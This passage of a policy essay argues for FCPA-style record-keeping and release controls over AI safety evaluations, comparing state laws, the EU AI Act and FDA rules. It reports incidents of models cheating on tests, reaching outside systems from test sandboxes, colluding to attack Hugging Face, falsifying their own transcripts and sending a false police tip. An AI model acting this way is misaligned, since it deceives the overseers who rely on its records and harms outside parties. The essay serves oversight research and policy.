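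The auditors will also depend on what developers choose to write down. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, auditors check each company against its own standards, so a developer with an undemanding framework should find it easier to pass. Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which would presumably include evaluation logs, but the law does not require the developer to have any. A developer must keep the audit report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but it may delete the logs the auditor examined unless its own framework promises otherwise. It can also forbid the auditor to copy or take away documents.

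California doesn't require such audits, but two laws of September 2026 address who should do them. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

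Developers don't have to hire one of these verifiers. California's system is voluntary, as the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, acknowledges, whereas the PCAOB's registration of accounting firms has force because listed companies must have their accounts audited. Developers may still have a reason to use the system, because an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. The agency must also consider a verifier's failure to keep adequate documentation when it decides how to suspend or remove verifiers, so California will have a documentation standard for AI auditors, though not for the tests they audit.

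### The European Union's documentation rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than any of the state laws. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If the model has "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and document its attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

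A code of practice published in July 2025 sets more detailed duties for companies that sign it. They agree to keep descriptions of their safety evaluations and the results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management. Their reports to the AI Office must include a few random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the office can check some of the scoring itself. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

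Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the AI Office asked for the documentation of the model whose danger score an engineer lowered to 12%, the company could be fined even if its executives were honest, because negligence might be enough. Negligence is easier to prove than the scienter that American fraud law requires, though the FCPA's books-and-records duty is stricter still.

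### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories include OpenAI, which is not an issuer, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which are.

The Accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. It originally set no dates for them, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal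 standards for those controls. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The Accord is not binding, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline.

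The layers look much like the financial oversight of a listed company, which has accounting controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. This does not prove that anyone copied securities law, since banks organize their risk management in similar layers. The leader of the task force, Jay Clayton, knows the system for listed companies well. He is now the director of national intelligence, and he chaired the SEC when it settled with Andeavor in 2020. But Trump announced Clayton's role several days after the signing, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

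The White House wants the controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They govern the behavior of models, while accounting controls mainly govern the behavior of people. Controls that stopped every escape from a test environment could still leave an engineer free to edit a score. None of the commitments with a deadline mentions keeping records.

At the launch, the vice president praised this approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Speed is probably the best argument for it. If the signatories keep their word, they will have auditors three months after signing, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months between its governor's signature and the first compulsory audits. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly as models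 change.

Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, one of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier executive order in June that democratic institutions should continue to develop safety frameworks, with technical expertise and broad input. A legislature could also develop such frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby's campaign against the Illinois law. At least some signatories do not seem to regard the Accord as a substitute for legislation.

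Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He wrote in October, and the new deadlines only partly address his objection, because each company still sets its own minimum standards. The FCPA also lets companies design their own controls, but it gives them four objectives to meet and lets the SEC sue if the controls are unreasonable, and the Accord has no equivalent of either.

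### Federal law and the states

A national law could replace the state rules or add to them. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the White House's proposed framework as not enacted. Other bills, including the FRONTIER Act, are pending in Congress.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a December 2025 White House order aimed at curbing state AI laws and warns that the Department of Justice could challenge the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it.

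The states have prepared for federal rules in different ways. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole Act, but only one that requires equivalent independent audits. That condition prevents a weaker federal standard from replacing the audit requirement, unless Congress expressly overrides state law.

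### The missing parts of the FCPA model

The table compares the main instruments with the FCPA and with the certifications and audits that Sarbanes-Oxley added. The EU column includes the code of practice.

| | FCPA and Sarbanes-Oxley | California and New York | Illinois | European Union | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Issuers | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Providers of general-purpose models | Six signatories |
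| Records to keep | Books, records and accounts | Originals of redacted material | Originals of redacted material, audit reports | Technical documentation, including test results | None in the dated commitments |
| Accuracy | Accurate in reasonable detail | No materially false public statements | No materially false public statements | No misleading answers to formal requests | No stated standard |
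| Controls | Internal accounting controls | Compliance with own framework | Compliance with own framework | Assigned responsibility for risks (code) | Company's own minimum standards |
| Who signs | Chief executive and finance chief | Nobody | Lead auditor | Nobody | Nobody, in the dated commitments |
| Outside audit | Yearly; some exempt from the audit of controls | None | Yearly from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (code) | Auditor hired by end of 2026 |
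| Penalty | Civil penalties; prison for knowing violations | Up to $1 million; New York up to $3 million for repeats | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

Nearly every part of the FCPA model has some counterpart in the table, but they are spread across different laws and promises. The EU has the best rules on documents, and Illinois has the audit requirement. A large American developer that sells its models in Europe will have to obey both from 2028, which may bring its practices closer to the FCPA model than any single legislature intended.

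The most important missing duty is to keep the evaluation log itself accurate, even if none of it is published. The state laws regulate what developers tell the public and the authorities. The EU regulates documentation, but a description of an evaluation and its results can leave out most of the transcripts, and a company may not learn that the description is wrong until a regulator asks.

None of these laws has an equivalent of Rule 13b2-1, which forbids any person to falsify a company's books. In all three states the attorney general can sue over a false statement or a failure to follow the safety framework, but the penalty falls on the developer, not on an engineer who alters a test score. Rule 13b2-2 also forbids executives to mislead financial auditors. Illinois requires developers to hire a safety auditor but does not forbid their executives to mislead that auditor.

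No senior officer has to certify that the safety records are accurate or that the controls over them work. Nobody has to check the recorded scores by repeating a sample of the tests, the way the tool wholesaler checks its records by counting its drills.

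## What an accurate safety evaluation record would be

A record-keeping duty for safety testing could borrow much of the FCPA's wording, but it would need substitutes for the transactions and assets that the FCPA covers.

The natural equivalent of a transaction is an evaluation run, meaning one attempt by a model at one question or task. A rule that covered only whole evaluations would let an employee raise a score by leaving out individual runs, much as a company can hide a bribe in a monthly total for consulting. A run should count from the moment the testing software starts it, even if a server crashes a second later. Careful bookkeepers do the same with a spoiled check, marking it void and keeping it so that the check numbers have no gaps.

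An identified model version can take the place of the asset, but a product name is too vague. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A score from one version may be a poor guide to another. A developer can identify the weights with a hash, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. The developer should also list the safeguards and standing instructions in use, since they affect what the model does.

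In this analogy, releasing a model version is the closest equivalent to disposing of an asset, though who must approve the release is a matter of internal controls.

### What to record for each run

| Field | What it must show | What a developer could otherwise hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights, safeguards, standing instructions | That it tested a tamer version than the one it sells |
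| Test version | The exact questions or tasks | That it dropped tasks after seeing the results |
| Settings | Tools, internet access and time limits actually in force | That the model had too little time to succeed |
| Transcript | Everything the model received, wrote and did | Wrong scores |
| Scoring | The method, the score, and who or what assigned it | That it changed methods to get a better score |
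| Exclusions and repeats | Every excluded or repeated run, with the reason | Bad results |
| Time | Start and end of the run | That it tested the model only after releasing it |
| Responsible person | An employee who answers for the run | Who made the decisions |

A test's actual settings may differ from those staff intended. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three outside organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had no internet access according to the instructions, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's testing environment had left a connection open. A log copied from the test's design would have recorded "no internet access" for every run and been unintentionally false, like a ledger entry that a clerk unknowingly copies from a false invoice.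 Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before each cyber evaluation and to confirm that every task can be solved.

### A short draft

The following text is the author's illustration and does not come from any bill.

> (a) A covered developer must make and keep records that, in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect every safety evaluation run it starts, including every run it stops, excludes or repeats. (b) The record of a run must identify the model version, test version, settings used, scoring method, score, start and end times, and responsible person. It must include the full transcript and the reason for any exclusion or repeat. (c) A correction must preserve the original entry and state who made the correction, when and why. No person may knowingly falsify or destroy a record that this section requires. (d) The developer must keep each record for as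 long as it uses or offers the model version, and for five years afterward.

Like the FCPA, paragraph (a) has no materiality threshold and does not excuse the company for innocent errors. Individuals are liable only for what they do knowingly, as under Section 13(b)(5). The retention period is close to the one New York's legislature passed in 2025 and then dropped. "Covered developer" could mean the same as "large frontier developer" in SB 53, which would include OpenAI.

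The definition of a safety evaluation should include every run of any test named in the developer's safety framework, whatever staff call the run at the time. If it covered only the tests that a developer relies on for a release, the developer could run a test five times, call the first four runs practice and keep a record of only the fifth.

### Sixty missing runs

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 5% of attempts. Staff plan 500 runs, complete 440 and exclude 60. The model succeeds in 12 of the 440, so the system card reports a rate of 2.7%. The rate appears to be below the threshold even allowing for chance, since the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 4.7%.

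Now suppose the model also succeeded in 14 of the 60 excluded runs. The rate is then 26 in 500, or 5.2%, and the developer should have added the safeguards.

Under the draft duty, the log would have 500 entries, and anyone who compared it with the system card would notice that the published figure left out 60 of them. A reviewer could score those 60 transcripts and find the 14 successes. The reviewer could also tell that the exclusions were not random, because removing 60 of the 500 runs at random would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of removing 14 or more of the 26 successes.

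That still wouldn't prove dishonesty. Perhaps the software discarded any run that lasted over two hours, and successful runs tended to last longer because the model kept exploring the network once it was inside. The recorded reason, "time limit", would then be true, and the developer would have made a mistake in its method. If an employee had instead written "server crash" to exclude successful runs, the company's record would be false and the employee would have violated paragraph (c).

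The company could also log all 60 exclusions honestly and still publish 2.7%. It would have complied with the records duty, but a state attorney general who wanted to sue over the system card would have the evidence in the company's own files.

The full log would not be enough to show whether the model is safe. The measured rate is 5.2%, with a margin of error from about 3.6% to 7.5%, so the true rate could be above or below the 5% threshold. The developer chose that threshold itself, and a simulated network may be easier or harder to enter than a real one. The log would give people who disagree about these points the same 500 runs to examine.

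METR faced this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In some runs, the model had exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. Counting those runs as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had published only one, readers would not have known how much the estimate depended on the way those runs were counted.

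### Checks that accountants have and testers lack

Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, in accounts whose totals must agree. When the manufacturer pays its $50,000 consulting fee, its cash falls and its expenses rise by the same amount, so the books won't balance if a clerk mistypes one of the figures. A test score has no second entry to check it against. This matters less than it seems, because double entry doesn't catch false descriptions, so the books still balance when a bribe is recorded as a bonus. Testers can also check that the runs they start equal the runs they complete plus the runs they exclude, and that the computing bill is roughly in proportion to the number of runs.

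The lack of agreed methods is a bigger problem. Accountants have settled which ways of valuing a coin dealer's stock are acceptable, but AI developers have no such list for tests. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt will report 5%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 40%, and both figures are accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company withheld negative findings. A records duty can make the developer write down which method it used and when it chose that method, but it can't determine which method is right. An "accurate" record would therefore be a true history of the test, which might still be a poor description of the model.

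Accountants can also compare a company's books with someone else's. Cardinal Health's records made it plain that Akorn's records of what Cardinal owed it were unreliable. On safety tests, Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed that summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. They were promoting a bill to license outside verifiers, and they concede that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and the target of one attack, had noticed something suspicious. But Hugging Face could notice only because the models had left the test. When a model answers questions about nerve agents on its developer's servers, nobody outside the company has a record of it.

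Even when an outsider has a record, somebody has to look at it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Both organizations had a record of the tip, but neither knew about it for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them, and found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

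Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on government websites, and says that those the company had identified had minimal real-world impact. In August, the company had acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The draft duty would not have revealed the tip any sooner, because it requires a developer to keep transcripts but does not require anyone to read them.

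An outside tester that runs its own evaluations has its own record of them. AISI found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and published a report on them in August 2026. That record covers only AISI's runs, though, so it can't be used to confirm what happened in the developer's.

The best substitute for a matching record is to run the test again. A model's answers vary, so another 500 runs would probably not produce exactly 26 successes, but if they produced 60, someone would have to explain the difference. Rerunning the test is possible only if the developer has kept the model version and the test, which is another reason to identify both exactly.

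### When a model can affect its own record

Unlike a drill in a stock count, an AI model may be able to recognize that it is being tested and alter the record of the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even an accurate log will contain good behavior that may not continue after release.

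A model can also score highly without the ability that the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a test's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model that AISI checked had tried this in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI regards its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that found the attempts may have missed some.

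When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often had not mentioned it. A log that contained only scores or the model's own summary of each run would therefore be of little use. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, which is possible only if the transcripts are kept.

In July 2026, some AI agents falsified transcripts of their own actions during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. In roughly 7% of them, agents had falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed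 one action when the agent had taken another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification but could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, and none gave times for individual actions. By OpenAI's account, agents later got into its own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

Rule 13b2-1 and paragraph (c) of the draft apply only to persons, so neither covers a model. But paragraph (a) makes the company responsible for a false record no matter how the falsehood got there. Liability for innocent errors, which can seem harsh in bookkeeping, makes more sense here because the developer decides where to store its logs and can put them on a system that the tested model cannot reach.

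The agents' reasoning suggests that they did this because they mistakenly expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts for signs of cheating. A developer that does score its tests from transcripts may give a model a reason to tamper with them, so a second record from another source would be safer. Wijk and colleagues had one, a copy of the messages that the agents had sent each other. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, much as an accountant checks a ledger against a bank statement. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

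### A closer precedent in drug testing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began regulating safety test records in the late 1970s, after its inspectors found careless and falsified animal studies. Its Good Laboratory Practice rules, 21 CFR Part 58, apply to the laboratory and animal studies that companies use to support applications to the agency. Other rules cover trials on people.

Part 58 contains most of the draft duty's requirements. A laboratory must write a protocol before the study begins and give reasons for any later change to it. A named study director is responsible for the whole study. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. The laboratory must keep the raw data needed to reconstruct the study. It must also identify each batch of the substance it tests and, for studies longer than four weeks, keep a reserve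 sample. Keeping that sample is the equivalent of storing the model version. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, monitors the work.

The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, calls for an automatic, time-stamped audit trail of every entry created, changed or deleted. If an engineer changed a danger score from 31% to 12% in such a system, the 31% would stay on file with the engineer's name and the time of the change.

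These rules are a better model than the FCPA for the content of a safety record. They cover companies that test their own products for danger and would profit from a good result, and they don't depend on double entry or on a customer with matching books. Requiring a protocol would also improve the draft duty. In the example of the 60 missing runs, a developer that had not written down its plan for 500 runs could have stopped early, after a lucky streak, without excluding any runs.

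The FDA's rules are less useful as a model for enforcement, because they depend on the agency's power over approvals. A company that wants to sell a new drug needs the FDA's permission, and the FDA can disregard a study if the laboratory refuses an inspection. An American AI developer needs no permission to release a model. The FCPA's duty applies whether or not the company is asking the government for anything.

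Scale is another difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. Nobody could initial each one, so software would have to fill in most fields, and a named employee would be responsible for a batch of runs. An AI model, unlike a laboratory rat, may also have been exposed to the test protocol.

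### Would developers test less, or write less down?

A manager who must keep every bad result for years may prefer not to run tests that could produce one. Companies documented more after 1977, according to GAO's survey, but this offers little reassurance because they could hardly avoid the duty by giving up the transactions that earned them money. An AI developer can avoid creating test records by barely testing a model before releasing it.

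A records duty on its own would probably discourage some optional testing, so it should accompany a rule that certain tests are compulsory. Other laws only partly provide such a rule. The EU requires evaluations of the largest models, but SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. Part 58 exempts basic exploratory studies, and a similar exemption here would let an engineer try ten questions on a model without creating a regulated record. The exemption should not cover tests named in the safety framework, because developers could otherwise call every test exploratory until they got a result they liked.

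The risk that staff will write less down is less serious for the log, because testing software can save transcripts automatically and deleting them would be a violation. Staff can more easily keep their opinions off the record. An employee who finds the exclusions suspicious may call a colleague instead of emailing, and no records duty is likely to prevent that. But someone would still have to enter a reason for each exclusion, and would risk personal liability by inventing one.

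Cost could also undermine the duty. Companies complained that Part 11 was expensive and discouraged them from using new technology, and in 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several of its requirements, including audit trails. Developers would have similar complaints about storing hundreds of millions of transcripts. Requiring only "reasonable detail" gives them some flexibility, for instance to keep full transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and less detailed records of routine ones.

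The law can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by penalizing false or missing records but never an alarming score. Developers may also find old records useful. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found the three incidents it reported in July. Staff noticed in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts, but only because they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to delete the transcripts in February.

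## Controls over release decisions, and who would check them

An accurate log does little good if the manager who approves a release never sees it. The FCPA requires internal controls as well as accurate records, and its four control objectives need only modest changes to fit an AI release. The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

> A covered developer must devise and maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that (1) nobody releases a model version, even to the developer's own staff, unless a named person has authorized the release under criteria written before the tests; (2) the developer records, at the time, the evidence that person saw and the reasons for the decision; (3) only authorized people have access to unreleased versions; and (4) before a public release, someone who did not run the tests compares the system card with the evaluation logs,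 and the version to be released with the version tested, and the developer resolves any differences. No person may knowingly circumvent these controls.

Authorization could still be general or specific, as it is for the tool wholesaler's purchases. A developer might let product managers approve small changes to the chat window but require the safety committee's approval for any change to the weights.

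The words "at the time" matter because a company that writes its reasons after an accident can cite evidence that nobody had read when the decision was made. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

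Under the fourth objective, comparing a system card with a log is a weaker check than the wholesaler's stock count, because the developer wrote both documents. Comparing the hashes of the tested and released versions helps because it examines the model itself. Rerunning a sample of the tests would do the same.

### One release, from training to sale

In the example of the developer whose model broke into a simulated network in 26 of 500 runs, training ends on March 1, and the head of research wants 300 engineers to start using the model to write code. Under the draft, this internal use already counts as a release. The head of safety authorizes it after a shorter set of tests, for those 300 people only, on servers that save every transcript. Five people can copy the weights.

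Internal use needs its own approval because it can cause harm and reveal problems long before a launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and wrote new tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

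By March 20 the testers have finished, and they report in their draft system card that the model succeeded in 2.7% of runs. A reviewer from another team compares the card with the log and asks about the 60 excluded runs. The testers score them, and the figure rises to 5.2%. This exceeds the 5% threshold in the company's safety framework, so the model needs extra safeguards, which will take until April 12. The reviewer also finds that the hashes don't match. Engineers had retrained the model slightly to make it more polite, and nobody had tested the retrained version. The company decides to release the version that was tested.

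On April 5 a competitor announces a launch, and the chief executive wants to release the model immediately. The company's procedure lets her override the release criteria, but she must give her reasons in writing, and the board's safety committee is notified automatically. Some overrides are sensible. If hackers are exploiting a model already on sale, the company may need to replace it with one it has barely tested. A complete ban on overrides would also be hard to enforce against the person who runs the company.

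If she signs the override, she has followed the controls, and the file shows that she knew about the 5.2%. If she instead phones an engineer and tells him to put the model on sale before anyone can object, she has circumvented the controls, and so has he if he knows the rule. Even a properly signed override could violate California's SB 53 unless the developer's published framework allows overrides, because the law requires a large developer to comply with that framework.

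### Following a procedure and deciding well

The signed override complies with the draft duty, but it may have been a terrible decision. The draft requires a developer to follow its own procedure, and compliance with a law that required good decisions would be much harder to audit.

To check the procedure, an auditor asks whether the right person signed, whether she signed before the release, what information she had and whether the card agrees with the log. An accountant who knows nothing about hacking could answer most of these questions. Judging the decision requires asking whether 5.2% is too dangerous, which depends on how closely the simulated network resembles real ones and what attackers could do with the model. Experts may disagree on each of these questions.

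METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of the harder kind of check. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Checking signatures would not have revealed this problem. But a regulator would have trouble treating it as a violation, because the conclusion could still be true.

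The FCPA also leaves the merits of a decision to management. The wholesaler's directors can buy a warehouse they don't need without violating the Act, as long as they authorize and record the purchase. Shareholders bear most of the loss from that mistake, but a reckless release may harm people with no stake in the developer. A duty to follow procedure therefore protects the public less well than it protects investors.

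The draft's most obvious gap is that a developer can write itself an easy procedure. If the procedure lets the chief executive release any model after considering the test results, nearly every release will comply. A developer could also raise its threshold from 5% to 50%. The draft limits this a little by requiring a separate reviewer and criteria written before the tests, but it sets no minimum standard for those criteria.

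Companies can also have good procedures and ignore them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had a documented list of risks and policies for handling incidents but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 data breach. An auditor can catch this by examining the computers as well as the policies. For AI developers, the paper suggests looking for cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. If an auditor found none in ten releases, either the models were all safe or the procedure was too easy to pass.

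### Auditors on the payroll

A company's internal auditors could do much of this checking. They report to the board, so they do not answer to the managers whose work they judge. In a paper they worked on at the research group Arcadia Impact, Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for an AI developer that wants an internal audit team.

The audit team's scope must be decided first. Audits of the models themselves give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, are the cheapest and most stable, but can miss technical failures like Equifax's. The draft duty would need all three but would rely mainly on the last two.

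A company that staffs internal audit with its own employees can keep sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may doubt the auditors' independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may also be trying to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and then brought most of it in-house by 2024.

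Most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. When the paper was written, major AI models were coming out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would have covered about three releases at once, after they were already out. Quarterly audits would keep up better but take staff away from safety work. Even a rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Software could check the simplest controls continuously, for instance by blocking a launch if the hashes differ.

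The last choice is how much access auditors get. They can learn what a company intends from its organization charts and board minutes, and what its staff do from interviews and incident records. To compare a system card with the logs, they also need technical records, which would be the most dangerous to leak. The paper suggests "clean rooms", isolated computers on which auditors can read such material but not export it. If a developer refuses this access, its auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance.

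### What an outside audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure the public on their own. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits, so that readers know how much confidence each audit justifies. They made the following estimates in January 2026 and described the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What it can detect | Rough cost | When feasible |
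|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Carelessness, selective reporting, policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate, sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

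They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. A first-level auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of what it does. A second-level auditor reads decision records, interviews staff and reruns some of the tests, and might be able to report that it had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is roughly what the draft duty requires. The cost would not be a serious obstacle for companies the size of Alphabet.

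But a second-level auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Suppose an employee hid the 14 successful break-ins by recording them as server crashes. An auditor who repeats the test 100 times should expect about five successes if the true rate is 5.2%, and about three if it is 2.7%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the auditor would have to rely on the log. A law that punishes people for falsifying logs would therefore be most useful alongside an audit at this level, because it would give employees a reason to keep accurate records.

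### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, which would include its release procedure.

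Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require some redactions. These terms are clearly better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The new terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended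 on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence.

The same episode shows the value of comparing public claims with private records. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who only looked for contradictions between a system card and the logs would have approved the statement.

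OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at the company, looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls placed on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Both projects could find serious flaws in OpenAI's tests, but neither is meant to check whether managers followed the release procedure.

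OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the company's new safety program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

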